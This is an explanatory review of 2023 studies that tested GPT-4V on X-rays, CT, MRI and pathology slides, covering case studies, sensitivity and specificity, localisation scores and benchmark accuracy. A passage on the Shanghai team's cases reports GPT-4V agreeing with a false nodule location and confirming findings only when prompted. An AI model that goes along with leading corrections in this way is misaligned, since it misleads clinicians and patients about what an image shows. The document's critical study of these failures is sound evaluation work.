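# Evaluations of GPT-4V on Medical Images in 2023 and What They Showed About Clinical Readiness

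## What GPT-4V was and what a medical image test has to show

GPT-4V, short for GPT-4 with vision, was a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-4 that could take images as well as text and answer written questions about them. OpenAI added it to ChatGPT in September 2023, and within weeks doctors and computer scientists were trying it on X-rays, CT and MRI scans, ultrasound images, slides of stained tissue and frames from endoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera into the body. They wanted to find out whether a general chatbot, not designed for medicine, could read such images well enough to help a doctor or a patient. OpenAI has since replaced the model several times, so its scores are out of date, but the methods remain relevant because researchers test newer models in much the same way.

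### Release and early access

OpenAI finished training GPT-4V in 2022, according to its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the safety document released with the model. Like the text-only GPT-4, the model first learned to predict the next word across a large body of text and images from the internet and licensed sources, and OpenAI then tuned it on human trainers' preferences. Selected users had access from March 2023, including Be My Eyes, which makes tools for blind people and whose test group grew from nearly 200 to 16,000 by September. Over a thousand other testers tried the model over three months, and OpenAI found requests for diagnoses and treatment recommendations in a sample of their prompts. The company released the model with a warning that it was unfit for any medical function.

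On 25 September OpenAI announced, in *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023), that paying subscribers would get image input over the following two weeks. Developers got access on 6 November, when OpenAI introduced a programming interface (API) that let their own programs send requests to the model. Crouse reported the release, made at the company's first developer conference, in *OpenAI DevDay* (2023). An image of 1080 by 1080 pixels cost $0.00765, so a researcher could submit 10,000 for about $77, plus the cost of the text.

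The new interface used GPT-4 Turbo, a later version with knowledge of events up to April 2023. "GPT-4V" therefore does not refer to the same system in every paper, and results from the chat page in October 2023 may differ from results through the API in December for that reason alone.

### Why the first tests were small

For about six weeks, anyone who wanted to test the model on medical images had to do it by hand. For *Can GPT-4V(ision) Serve Medical Applications?*, Wu, Lei and colleagues (2023) opened a new chat for each case so that nothing carried over from the previous one, uploaded the images, typed one or two questions and judged the replies against a reference. They covered 92 radiology cases with 266 images, 20 pathology images and a dozen tasks of marking a structure on a scan. They presented the evaluation as qualitative only.

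A chat accepted at most four images, which matters most for CT and MRI because these scans are three-dimensional, and a radiologist scrolls through them as a stack of slices, often hundreds. Wu and colleagues took their cases from Radiopaedia, a website where doctors post teaching cases, and submitted the slices that the contributing radiologist had chosen as most relevant. They also kept the contributor's brightness setting, or window. A CT scan holds more shades of grey than a screen can usefully show at once, so the window determines whether lung, bone or soft tissue stands out.

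This preparation made the task easier because someone who knew the diagnosis had already chosen the right slice and window, which is a good part of a radiologist's work in a hospital. It also made the task harder because the model couldn't see the neighbouring slices, which are needed to tell a small round nodule from a blood vessel running end-on through the image. A score on key slices could therefore overestimate or underestimate performance on the whole scan, and it is impossible to tell which from such a test alone.

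By October 2026 OpenAI's developer guide allowed 1,500 images in one request, so the limit no longer ruled out many complete scans, though the guide still described the models as unsuitable for reading CT. For ChatGPT, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ* lists PNG, JPEG and GIF, but hospitals store scans in DICOM, a medical format. Someone still has to export the pictures, which fixes the window.

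### The ladder of tasks

Reading a medical image involves several tasks of very different difficulty. One example is a chest X-ray of a patient with a pneumothorax, in which air trapped between the lung and the chest wall makes the lung collapse.

In the most basic test, the model names the modality, or type of image, such as an X-ray. In the next, it names the body part, such as the chest. Clinicians learn almost nothing from either answer, since they ordered the scan. Both still matter, because a model that mistakes a pelvis for a knee, as GPT-4V did with one MRI in the set that Wu and colleagues used, cannot say anything useful about the patient. The answers are also easy to guess. With eight modalities to choose from, a random guess is right one time in eight, and most modalities look very different from each other.

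Detecting an abnormality is the most basic task that could change a patient's care. An answer of "abnormal" could move an X-ray to the front of the radiologist's queue or prompt a second look. Because the question is yes-or-no, random guessing scores about 50% on a test set split evenly between normal and abnormal images. The two kinds of error also differ greatly in harm, since a missed collapsed lung can kill, while a false alarm takes a few minutes of a doctor's time and perhaps leads to another scan.

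Treatment depends on the diagnosis, but there are hundreds of possible diseases, and for many images an honest radiologist gives a short list of candidates in order of likelihood. Testers therefore have to decide whether a list that contains the right answer counts as correct, and what to tell the model besides the image. A tall young man with sudden chest pain and breathlessness probably makes a doctor think of pneumothorax before any X-ray, so a model given this history can name the disease without using the image. Testers can detect this by asking the same question without the image, which is called a text-only control.

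Locating an abnormality tells the doctor where to put a drain. It also makes the answer easier to check, because a reader can spot a box around the wrong area faster than an error in a sentence. Left and right are a known source of error because doctors view a scan as if the patient were facing them, so the right side of the image shows the patient's left side.

Writing the report combines all the simpler tasks. Radiologists spend much of their time on reports, so this task attracts the most commercial interest. The doctor who ordered the scan usually acts on the report without studying the images. A full report also covers what is normal, such as the heart size, the other lung and the ribs, and each of those statements can be wrong. Scoring it properly requires an equally complete reference. The Radiopaedia descriptions mostly cover what is abnormal, so Wu and colleagues marked a statement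 as definitely wrong only where it contradicted the description, and left the rest for expert readers to judge.

Success on one task does not guarantee success on a more basic one. A language model can write a well-organised report on an X-ray but miss the main abnormality, or name the correct disease from the patient's history but draw the bounding box around the wrong area. A study that scores one task therefore supports conclusions only about that task.

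### Sensitivity, specificity, overlap and hallucination

Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a reader, human or machine, separates patients who have a condition from those who don't. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance for makers of software that marks suspicious areas on scans, defines sensitivity as the probability of a positive result in patients who have the condition. It defines specificity as the probability of a negative result in patients who do not. For example, suppose a test set has 200 chest X-rays, 50 with a pneumothorax and 150 without. A model that flags 40 of the 50 has a sensitivity of 80%. If it correctly reports no pneumothorax in 135 of the other 150, its specificity is 90%.

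Many papers on GPT-4V report accuracy instead. *Advancing medical imaging with language models* (Hu, Qian and colleagues, 2024) defines accuracy as correct predictions divided by all predictions. In this example, that is 175 out of 200, or 87.5%. A program that always answered "normal" would score 75% on the same set while missing every collapsed lung, so an accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows the mix of cases.

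Researchers measure location accuracy with intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted box and the correct box divided by the total area they cover. A perfect match scores 1 and a complete miss scores 0. Suppose the correct box is 100 by 100 pixels and the model draws a box of the same size 50 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 5,000 square pixels and together cover 15,000, so the IoU is only 0.33 even though the predicted box covers half the target. The score also depends on how many attempts count. Wu and colleagues collected at least four boxes for each target and scored both the best one and the average of them all. The best box estimates the most the model could do, but a doctor who asks once can't know whether the answer is the best one.

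A hallucination is a finding, structure or measurement that the model reports but the image does not show, such as a 2 cm nodule in a clear lung. The hallucination rate depends on the unit counted. If 20 reports of ten statements each contain 12 invented findings spread over eight reports, the rate is 6% of statements or 40% of reports. Wu and colleagues define hallucination more broadly, as any response that sounds natural but is incorrect, nonsensical or unfaithful to the input, including reports that omit an obvious abnormality. Under the first definition, that omission is a miss and lowers sensitivity. Rates from two papers can be compared only when both use the same definition and the same unit.

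### What clinical readiness means

A system is clinically ready when there is evidence that it is accurate, consistent and safe enough for a stated use with patients. The stated use determines which errors matter, so it has to be specific. "Reads chest X-rays" is too vague to test, but "Marks suspected pneumothorax on adult chest X-rays, for a radiologist who will read every one of them" is not. A system used this way can be allowed more false alarms than one that works without a radiologist. The FDA wrote its guidance for detection software well before ChatGPT could accept images, but the same principle applies to both. The evidence has to concern the intended use by the intended user.

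The test needs a reference standard, the answer that counts as correct. This may be the judgement of a panel of radiologists, a CT scan that confirms what an X-ray suggested, or a biopsy. For malignant tumours, the usual standard is examination of the tissue. If the reference is one doctor's report, some of the answers marked as the model's errors will be the doctor's mistakes.

Patients in the test should resemble patients in practice, and collections of interesting cases rarely do. Suppose a model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. In a test set of 1,000 images where half show disease, it flags 500 images, 450 of them correctly. In a screening clinic where 20 people in 1,000 have the disease, it flags 116 people, and only 18 of them, fewer than one in six, have it. The FDA accepts test sets to which makers have added extra diseased cases, because a representative sample of a rare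 disease would have to be very large, but it warns that this enrichment is likely to change how readers perform. It also accepts data collected from consecutive cases at each hospital. Wu and colleagues list as a limitation that most of their cases were abnormal. They used only cases that went online in 2023, after GPT-4V's training had ended, so the model was unlikely to have seen the answers.

Consistency has to be tested separately, because an average score doesn't show it. In one of the Shanghai team's cases, GPT-4V listed possible abnormalities when asked to diagnose a CT slice of a bleeding brain, but described the same slice as normal when asked to write a report. The answer a doctor received would have depended on the wording of the question.

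Finally, the evidence has to match the way people will use the system. In a standalone test, the model reads the images by itself. In an assisted test, clinicians read the same cases with and without the model's help, and researchers measure the difference in their performance. For assisted tests, the FDA recommends several readers, unaided reading as the control, and at least four weeks between sessions so that readers don't remember the cases. Standalone scores cannot replace this comparison, because a program that scores well alone may still distract its users or lead them to trust it on images it gets wrong.

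### Software cleared for one task

Hospitals already had radiology software with evidence of this kind. By December 2025 the FDA's list of authorised AI devices included 1,039 for radiology, nearly 80% of the total, according to Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026). When GPT-4V came out, a typical product did one job. The consultancy Innolitics hosts data on one that finds dark spots around the roots of teeth on dental X-rays. On its own, the tool had a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 82.2% when each X-ray counted as one case, but sensitivity fell to 66.4% when each spot was counted separately. The maker also tested the tool as an aid on 379 X-rays, about half of which had at least one spot, and its stated dental use was clear throughout. Another cleared tool, Aorta-CAD, reached 91.0% sensitivity and 89.6% specificity on 5,000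 images, according to Innolitics' *Reference Guide for Testing Expectations for AI/ML-Enabled SaMD*.

GPT-4V would respond to a dental X-ray, a brain scan or a photograph of a rash, but it had no list of supported findings and no published error rate for any of them. Its output was also harder to score than that of detection software, which generally computes a number for each image. The software's maker chooses the cut-off above which it raises an alarm, trading sensitivity against specificity. GPT-4V wrote prose, often with phrases such as "could be suggestive of", and each research team had to decide for itself whether that counted as a yes.

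By 2026 the range of cleared products had begun to broaden. In September the FDA cleared a chest X-ray program from DeepHealth that detects and locates lung nodules, pneumothorax and several other abnormalities, according to Hall (2026), in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*. Imaging Technology News, in *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026), describes the program as built on a foundation model, a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt. A month earlier DeepHealth had won clearance for a tool that finds and characterises lesions and writes the report, but only for breast ultrasound, as Reuter reported in *DeepHealth gets FDA nod for AI tool that reads ultrasounds, creates reports* (2026). Software that drafts chest X-ray reports was at an earlier stage. Aidoc's version received the FDA's breakthrough designation in June,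 according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026), and Harrison.ai announced the same designation for its own software that November in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). The designation gives a company closer contact with the regulator during development but does not permit it to sell the product.

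## Case studies by the developer and by outside researchers

The first published evidence on GPT-4V and medical images came from case studies, in which testers showed the model an image and noted what it got right and wrong. Three appeared in September and October 2023. OpenAI published its own testers' findings, Microsoft researchers published a small selection of examples, and the Shanghai team that had uploaded 92 radiology cases by hand published each case with the errors marked.

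### OpenAI's medical testers

Before releasing GPT-4V, OpenAI asked outside experts to look for failures, a practice known as red teaming. Those with medical training asked the model for medical advice, often about medical images. They considered its answers from the perspectives of both a layperson seeking advice and a trained professional, who is more likely to notice a mistake.

The testers found that the model could answer the same question about a scan correctly one time and wrongly another. It also confused left and right, which OpenAI described as very dangerous because a doctor might treat the wrong side of the body. Because of these findings, OpenAI released the model with a warning that it was unfit for any medical function.

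OpenAI's verdict against all medical use of GPT-4V was broader than the evidence it published. The company didn't report how many medical testers, images or wrong answers there were, so readers can't tell whether the model misread one scan in three or one in thirty. Ruling out every medical use was reasonable if OpenAI couldn't predict when the model would fail, but researchers who wanted an error rate had to measure it themselves.

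Some of the other failures could affect medical scans, although the published examples are not medical. When testers showed GPT-4V two state flags and asked which state to move to, it favoured whichever flag came first. Image order could also affect its reading of a CT or MRI study, which it receives as several pictures. In scientific figures, GPT-4V ran neighbouring labels together and missed characters. Similar errors could affect the labels and measurements on ultrasound images, which doctors need.

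OpenAI measured how often GPT-4V refused certain requests, finding, for example, that it refused to name a person in a photograph more than 98% of the time. The company published no refusal rate for requests to diagnose a scan, and did not include them in its list of requests that GPT-4V should refuse.

### Microsoft's selected examples

In *The Dawn of LMMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2023) tried an early version of GPT-4V on material ranging from internet memes to car insurance claims to show what it might be capable of. An LMM, or large multimodal model, is a language model that also accepts other input such as images. The researchers said that they had selected interesting examples, that some complex ones worked only with specially designed prompts, and that the same abilities might not appear with other images.

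The researchers' medical examples began with short questions. GPT-4V correctly identified a break in the outer edge of a foot as a Jones fracture and pointed out partly buried wisdom teeth on a jaw X-ray. The researchers then asked it to write full reports as an expert radiologist, which a medical professional checked. Six of the reports covered a single examination.

| Image | Main finding in GPT-4V's report | Reviewer's verdict |
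|---|---|---|
| Abdominal X-ray | Partial blockage of the small bowel | Correct |
| Knee MRI | Fluid in the joint and a torn meniscus | Correct |
| Wrist X-ray, with patient history | Fracture of the radius near the wrist | Correct |
| Hand and wrist X-ray, no history | Normal | Missed an obvious fracture of the radius |
| Chest CT | Nodule of 1.3 cm in the left lung, possibly cancer | Nodule on the wrong side, measurement invented |
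| Brain MRI | Large mass in the left parietal lobe, probably a high-grade glioma | Correct |

Four correct reports out of six can't serve as a success rate, because the researchers picked the six cases. One of the four may also have depended on the prompt's text rather than the X-ray. The prompt described a 32-year-old woman with wrist pain after a fall on her outstretched hand. Such a fall is the classic cause of the fracture GPT-4V correctly reported, so a medical student could guess the diagnosis from the text. On another wrist X-ray, with no history in the prompt, GPT-4V reported intact bones where the reviewer saw an obvious break in the same bone. This comparison does not prove that the text supplied the answer, because the images were different and Yang and colleagues report no run of the first prompt without its image.

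The chest CT report contained the most harmful errors. Doctors use a lung nodule's size to decide whether to repeat the scan months later or investigate at once, so an invented diameter can change a patient's treatment. GPT-4V also recommended a biopsy, and a doctor who relied on the report would have looked in the wrong lung.

Two further reports compared an older chest X-ray with a newer one. The prompts gave the earlier diagnosis, pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). GPT-4V reported that one patient had improved and the other had got worse, which matched the professional's notes. This is weak evidence because there were only two likely answers. The match was also partial, since GPT-4V wrote that the improved patient's fluid had gone, while the professional wrote only that it was improving.

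Four of the eight reports were dated 1 January 2021, and two named the patients as John Doe and Jane Doe, although the printed prompts supplied neither dates nor names. A reader would recognise these as template entries, but the false diameter appeared in the same format and looked like a real measurement. Yang and colleagues suggested that doctors could save time by using the format as a template, but they did not test this. A radiologist would still have to check every line of a "normal" wrist report against the image.

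### How the Shanghai team chose and marked its cases

The Shanghai team's radiology cases covered 17 body systems, from the brain and heart to obstetrics and paediatrics. The team did not include endoscopy, but another case survey, discussed later, did.

The Shanghai team used only cases from 2023 to guard against memorised answers, since Radiopaedia prints the diagnosis beside the scan. Yang and colleagues followed a stricter rule for the same reason, generally using images that were not online or dated from after April 2023. For the localisation tests, which involved drawing boxes, the Shanghai team's images came mostly from public research collections, one of them released in 2019, so the date rule gave no protection there. Familiarity with those images would have helped the model, but it still did badly on them.

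Radiopaedia scores each case on how complete its information is, and the team generally chose cases above 90%. They usually skipped cases with more than four images, because choosing among them might have left out a crucial one. This favoured diseases that a few images can show. One ankle MRI they included had nearly a hundred slices, and the team acknowledged that the few they could submit might not have been enough for a correct reading.

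The team varied the wording of its questions to see whether the answers stayed consistent. In the published cases it coloured wrong statements red, correct ones green and uncertain ones yellow, and it used the same colours in the reference text to show the evidence for each verdict, which lets a reader with medical training check the marking. The team could not calculate an error rate from this marking because many of GPT-4V's statements had no counterpart in the Radiopaedia descriptions.

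### From naming the image to finding the disease

GPT-4V named the imaging modality correctly in most of the radiology cases, and usually the body part as well. It could generally tell whether a slice ran across the body or along it, and it recognised the two standard views of a mammogram. It failed at some finer distinctions. In one stroke case, for example, it mislabelled most of the MRI sequences, which are different kinds of image of the same tissue.

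GPT-4V did much worse at diagnosis. Given a single MRI slice from a patient with a meningioma, a usually benign tumour of the membranes around the brain, it listed several possible diseases, none of them correct. Given four images, it produced a more specific but still wrong answer, describing the features as typical of glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. In a case of Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels that mostly affects children, it offered broad categories of heart and vessel disease that would fit many patients.

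The model did better when the abnormality stood out, as a coin-like object in the chest did. It also detected implanted devices, though it mistook a nerve stimulator for a pacemaker.

When the team asked for a report, GPT-4V filled in a standard template and marked most entries as normal. It found nothing suspicious on mammograms of a woman with breast cancer, although the reference included distorted tissue in the left breast and enlarged lymph nodes. It reported no abnormality on the chest X-rays of a child with sickle cell anaemia, whose heart and spleen were enlarged, and no stones on the X-ray of a patient with a stone in the ureter. The team, which defined hallucination broadly, called this a hallucination of normality.

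Text on an image could also distract the model. When asked what an ultrasound of the leg veins showed, GPT-4V explained the printed abbreviations and machine settings but did not mention the clots that filled the veins.

### One brain scan, two prompts

The inconsistency mentioned in the previous section concerned a patient with an extensive subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding into the fluid-filled space around the brain. Fresh blood looks white on CT. The reference describes blood in the spaces at the base of the brain, in the grooves of its surface and, in small amounts, in all four of its fluid-filled chambers.

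The team first asked for the diagnosis. GPT-4V described a white area deep in the left side of the brain and suggested bleeding inside the brain tissue, a blocked artery or some other mass as possible causes. The team credited it with recognising an abnormality, which was generous because the location was wrong and the correct kind of bleeding was not on the list. Still, a doctor who read the answer would have suspected a haemorrhage and acted quickly.

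Then the team asked for a radiology report on the same scan. GPT-4V wrote that the grooves and the spaces at the base of the brain looked preserved, that no area was abnormally light or dark, and that there was no acute finding. According to the reference, those same grooves and spaces contained blood. The team normally asked follow-up questions in the same chat, so the first answer was probably still in the conversation when GPT-4V contradicted it.

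The wording probably made a difference, because a request for "the diagnosis" implies that there is something to diagnose, while a request for a report encourages the model to fill in the template with its normal entries. But the published case includes only one answer to each prompt, and OpenAI's testers had seen answers to the same question change. Chance may therefore account for part of the difference, and the team could have separated the two effects by running each prompt ten times. The team did repeat a prompt in a different case, where contrast fluid was leaking after surgery on the urethra. GPT-4V gave much the same answer each time and missed the leak.

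### Patient history, hints and corrections

The patient information the team gave GPT-4V had a large effect on its answer. One man had air in his urine, was passing urine through the rectum and had a history of diverticulitis, an inflammation of small pouches in the bowel wall. Given this history, GPT-4V reported pouches in the bowel, gas in the bladder and a probable passage between bladder and rectum. Without it, the model described normal bones and a foreign object near the hip. The first report was right about the main finding, the passage, but left out a stent and several stones that the X-rays showed but the symptoms did not suggest.

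Another patient had unstable high blood pressure and a raised level of a hormone breakdown product that certain tumours cause. Given this history, GPT-4V described a mass in the left adrenal gland and suspected a phaeochromocytoma, the tumour most doctors would think of first. Without the history, it found nothing wrong in the abdomen. The team took this as evidence that history helps the model find lesions and judge them correctly. But GPT-4V had put the mass where the text made it likely. According to the reference, both adrenal glands were normal, and the patient had a closely related tumour lower down, beside the point where the aorta divides.

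Clinical history could also mislead GPT-4V. The team showed it a scan of a patient with a fatty tumour and said that the doctors wanted to rule out a kidney stone. GPT-4V then suggested that the marked area could be a stone, although the patient had none.

Marks on the image had a similar effect. GPT-4V reported no mass on an unmarked scan, but when the team supplied a copy with a circle drawn on it, the model reported a possible mass in the liver. The team counted this answer as correct because a mass was present, although the mass was on the left side near the kidney.

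The team also found that GPT-4V could correct itself with guidance. Its main example is the pelvic MRI that the model first took for a knee. When the team pointed out the mistake, GPT-4V apologised, reinterpreted the arrows as pointing to the uterus and suggested fibroids, among other conditions. The team called this an accurate diagnosis. The patient did have fibroids, but the arrows marked endometriosis in the wall of the rectum, which the model did not mention.

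A model that accepts true corrections may also accept false ones. GPT-4V placed a lung nodule in the right upper lobe. When the next prompt gave the location as the right lower lobe, the model agreed that the nodule appeared to be there. After reporting the mammograms as normal, it confirmed distorted tissue in the left breast when the team asked about that exact area. The team concluded that GPT-4V does better on specific questions than on reports. A fair test would also have asked about distortion in the healthy breast, because a model that tends to agree with the question would have said yes to both.

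### Refusals and cautious wording

GPT-4V sometimes declined to diagnose. Given an ultrasound of a neck lump, it named the type of image and advised the user to see a professional. When the team then asked whether the lump looked uniform, the model correctly described a mixed texture. In another case, it answered a request for a report by asking how it could help, and described the image only when the team repeated the request. It also sometimes refused when asked whether an abnormality was present, so in some localisation tests the team skipped that question and asked directly for the bounding box.

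These refusals make the diagnostic results harder to interpret, because a refusal doesn't show whether GPT-4V could have found the disease. Some of the vague lists may also come from how OpenAI trained the model to respond rather than from a failure to read the image, and a test through the chat page can't separate the two. But refusals can't explain the reports that described abnormal scans as normal, since GPT-4V gave incorrect answers in those cases.

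Most of the answers included phrases such as "appears to be" and "could be", along with advice to consult a doctor. The team left many of the disclaimers out of the published cases to make them easier to read. The disclaimers would not have helped a patient tell which answers to believe. Both answers about the brain haemorrhage recommended consulting a radiologist, including the one that found nothing wrong.

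### Drawing boxes around organs and lesions

For localisation, the team gave GPT-4V the size of the image in pixels and asked for the corners of a box around the target. In most cases the target's presence was confirmed first, so the scores measure only whether the model could then locate it.

The mean intersection over union (IoU) was 0.16, the score two boxes of equal size get when they share a little over a quarter of their area. Boxes around a liver tumour, a breast mass and a hand fracture missed completely on every attempt, though the printed prompt for the breast image mistakenly named an enlarged heart. The best result was 0.57, for a brain tumour. Results often varied between attempts. For a collapsed lung, the best box scored 0.14 and the average of the boxes 0.03.

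The team also turned some images around and repeated the test. The table gives the IoU of the averaged box.

| Target | Original image | Turned image |
|---|---|---|
| Sacrum, on a spine MRI | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Cerebellum, on a brain MRI | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Brain tumour, on MRI | 0.57 | 0.35 |

When the team flipped the image so that the sacrum, the bone at the base of the spine, was at the top, GPT-4V still drew its box near the bottom, where an anatomy book would show the bone. Its partial success on the original image therefore owed much to general knowledge of where the sacrum usually is. The model seems to have made a similar guess when it counted two kidneys in a slice that showed one. Its localisation of the tumour held up better when the image was turned, which fits this explanation because a tumour has no standard position. With so few images, the pattern is only suggestive.

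### Twenty cancers under the microscope

The pathology images came from PathologyOutlines, a reference website for pathologists. Each showed a small area of tissue from a different malignant tumour. A pathologist would move around the whole slide and change the magnification, so this test had the same limitation as the key slices.

The team questioned GPT-4V in two rounds. In the first, they asked for a report without giving any other information, to test whether the model could recognise the type of image and the organ on its own. In the second, they named the organ and asked for the most likely diagnosis. This separates errors in diagnosis from errors in recognising the organ, since a model may misjudge a tissue only because it has not identified where the sample came from.

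GPT-4V recognised all 20 images as stained tissue and wrote structured reports on them. Much of the content was generic, such as descriptions of purple nuclei and pink surroundings, which the standard stain produces in nearly any tissue. Telling it the organ often changed its answer but seldom led to a clear diagnosis. By the team's count, GPT-4V diagnosed three tumours correctly (in the bladder, brain and mouth), called four images normal (cervix, colon, oesophagus and pancreas) and gave vague answers on the other 13.

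These categories are imprecise. GPT-4V identified the mouth cancer as a precancerous change, and the team accepted this as correct. It suggested the right type of cancer for a nasal cavity tumour, but the team classed that answer as vague. According to the team's captions, six of the 13 vague answers included the right disease among the possibilities. Some of the other seven were plainly wrong. GPT-4V interpreted a lung cancer as scarring and a kidney cancer as inflammation, and a doctor who followed either answer would have left the cancer untreated.

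### What hand-picked cases can show

A single case can prove that a failure is possible. The brain haemorrhage case showed that GPT-4V does not reliably notice extensive bleeding on a CT slice. It also reported abnormal scans as normal across many organs and types of scan, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The successes are weaker evidence, because testers who can choose their examples can usually find some that work, and because several correct answers could have come from the text alone.

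Cases chosen in this way cannot show how often a failure happens. If the 20 pathology images had been a random sample of cancers, calling four of them normal would be consistent with a true error rate of about 6% to 44%. They were not, so even that wide range doesn't apply to the slides in a hospital laboratory.

The choice of cases may also have made GPT-4V look worse than it would on routine work. Doctors post unusual cases on Radiopaedia, and the set includes tumours that many general radiologists rarely see. The team did not have doctors read the same few slices without the patient's history, so there is no human score to compare with the model's.

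Nearly every case was abnormal, so the study provides little evidence about false alarms. GPT-4V's tendency to report normal results greatly lowered its score here, but the same tendency would produce many more correct answers in a clinic where most X-rays are normal. One of the questions with a normal answer came from the Kawasaki case, where the team asked whether the coronary arteries had an anomaly. GPT-4V replied that the limited view made it hard to tell, which was neither a false alarm nor a correct reading.

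## Scores on benchmark questions, reports and localisation

A medical image benchmark is a public dataset of images and questions with reference answers, which researchers can use to measure how often a model is wrong and to compare models. Two teams tested GPT-4V on such datasets in October 2023. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal ChatGPT for Medical Applications*, typed 133 questions about pathology and radiology images into the chat page. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Evaluation of GPT-4V's Multimodal Capability for Medical Image Analysis*, used three public datasets to test short answers, full reports and localisation. The two teams' results differ widely, partly because they marked the answers differently.

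### 133 questions with one attempt each

Yan and colleagues, most of them computer scientists at Lehigh University, took 77 questions from PathVQA, a set of more than 30,000 questions about pathology images. They took another 37 from VQA-RAD, for which clinicians wrote questions about X-rays and CT and MRI scans of the head, chest and abdomen. The last 19 came from PMC-VQA, which draws on published medical articles. They picked the questions by hand to cover a range of types and difficulty, and opened a new chat for each.

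The team marked strictly and gave GPT-4V only one attempt, because a patient can't give a virtual doctor a second chance. It marked refusals and incomplete answers wrong, such as naming one ventricle when the question asked for two. It accepted cautious wording if the meaning was clear. When the question was whether a brain showed atrophy, or shrinkage, "It appears to be atrophy" would have passed. GPT-4V replied that there might be "volume changes", which could mean growth or shrinkage, so the team marked it wrong. The team members who judged the answers were AI practitioners, and they said that future work should involve medical experts.

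| Questions | Easy | Medium | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathology (77) | 15 of 20 (75.0%) | 5 of 33 (15.2%) | 2 of 24 (8.3%) | 29.9% |
| Radiology (56) | 13 of 16 (81.3%) | 13 of 22 (59.1%) | 2 of 18 (11.1%) | 50.0% |

The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages. For pathology, they add up to 22 correct answers, but the overall score implies 23, so one of the published figures is slightly wrong.

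The fall from easy to hard questions matters more than either overall score. Easy questions mostly asked for the modality or a simple position, while hard ones often asked for a diagnosis. The case studies had found the same pattern, and these scores quantify it. The overall scores depend on how many questions of each kind the team chose. In radiology, a set of only easy questions would have given 81%, and a set of only hard ones 11%. The hard score is imprecise, since 2 correct answers out of 18 are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 33%.

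Some of GPT-4V's wrong answers reflected the words or marks that came with the image. One question about a fluorescent stain mentioned systemic sclerosis and Sjögren syndrome, two autoimmune diseases. GPT-4V identified antinuclear antibodies, a broad family that occurs in both diseases, but the reference answer was one specific member of that family. On another image, GPT-4V pointed to the lymph node under the arrow whether the team asked about an abnormal node or a normal one.

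### Whether 35.3% is worse than guessing

GPT-4V got 35.3% of the closed pathology questions right. Yan and colleagues pointed out that random guessing would score 50%, and concluded that the model's answers were not clinically meaningful. However, the result doesn't establish that GPT-4V did worse than guessing.

The sample is too small to distinguish the score from chance. A score of 35.3% is consistent with 12 correct answers out of 34. The 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true success rates compatible with that result, runs from about 21% to 52% and includes 50%. Someone who flipped a coin for all 34 answers would end up at least this far from the expected 17, in either direction, about 12% of the time. The score is also consistent with 6 out of 17, which would be weaker evidence, and with 18 out of 51, for which the probability would be about 5%.

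The marking rule lowers the score further, because GPT-4V lost the mark whenever it was vague or refused, while a coin always gives a definite answer. If GPT-4V had hedged on 10 of the 34 questions and guessed at random on the other 24, it would on average have got 12 right, which is the reported score. Yan and colleagues don't say how many replies they marked wrong for vagueness, so readers can't tell whether GPT-4V gave many false answers or many evasive ones.

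A vague reply wastes a doctor's time, but the doctor then looks at the slide, whereas a definite wrong answer may go into the patient's record. Counting refusals and vague replies separately from wrong answers would have shown how often each occurred. Even so, the correction only raises GPT-4V's accuracy to that of a coin toss. The hard questions, where it got 4 out of 42 right, better support the team's advice against using it for diagnosis.

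### Short answers and string matching

Liu and colleagues, mainly at the University of Sydney and Tencent, used the standard VQA-RAD test of 451 questions. In the prompt, they explained how closed and open questions differ and gave seven examples, to get replies in the dataset's format.

On closed questions, GPT-4V scored 61.4%, against 81.2% for Q2ATransformer, the best specialist model in the comparison. If closed questions make up the same share of the test as of the whole dataset, there were about 260 of them, which gives a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. GPT-4V therefore did better than chance but clearly worse than Q2ATransformer.

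Part of the gap comes from the answer format. Most of the specialist models choose from a fixed list of answers, but GPT-4V sometimes answered a yes-or-no question with a paragraph and lost the mark. Liu and colleagues don't report how many marks it lost this way.

The effect was much larger on open questions. A trained radiologist marked 100 of GPT-4V's open answers and accepted 57. The usual method counts an answer as correct only if it matches the stored one, and by that standard 9 were correct. For one image the question was which organ system it showed, and the stored answer was the chest. GPT-4V named the skeleton and the respiratory system, which is more precise but doesn't match.

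The 57% figure is more accurate than 9%, though it may be too high. Where the stored answer was "mediport", a small port under the skin for giving drugs, GPT-4V wrote "A foreign body or medical device". Liu and colleagues praised this as a more general answer, but a doctor reading the image would want to know which device it was. Another question concerned a lesion in the right frontal lobe, and GPT-4V listed the brain structures that such a lesion might affect. Liu and colleagues noted that it seemed to have answered from general knowledge without using the image. The radiologist did not mark any specialist model's open answers, so the 57% cannot be compared directly with a score for those models.

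### Newer models on the question sets

Later models have done better on VQA-RAD, although the scoring also changed. Florea, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner*, used the 251 yes-or-no questions in the test and had each model reason in writing before choosing one option. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?*, scored answers with rules that recognise synonyms and contradictions. The table gives accuracy on closed questions.

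| Model | Accuracy | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 61.4% | Match with the stored answer |
| GPT-4o | 69.9% | Choice of one option |
| GPT-5 | 70.9% | Choice of one option |
| GPT-5.1 | 67.6% | Rules with synonyms |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.0% | Rules with synonyms |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0% | Rules with synonyms |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.4% | Rules with synonyms |

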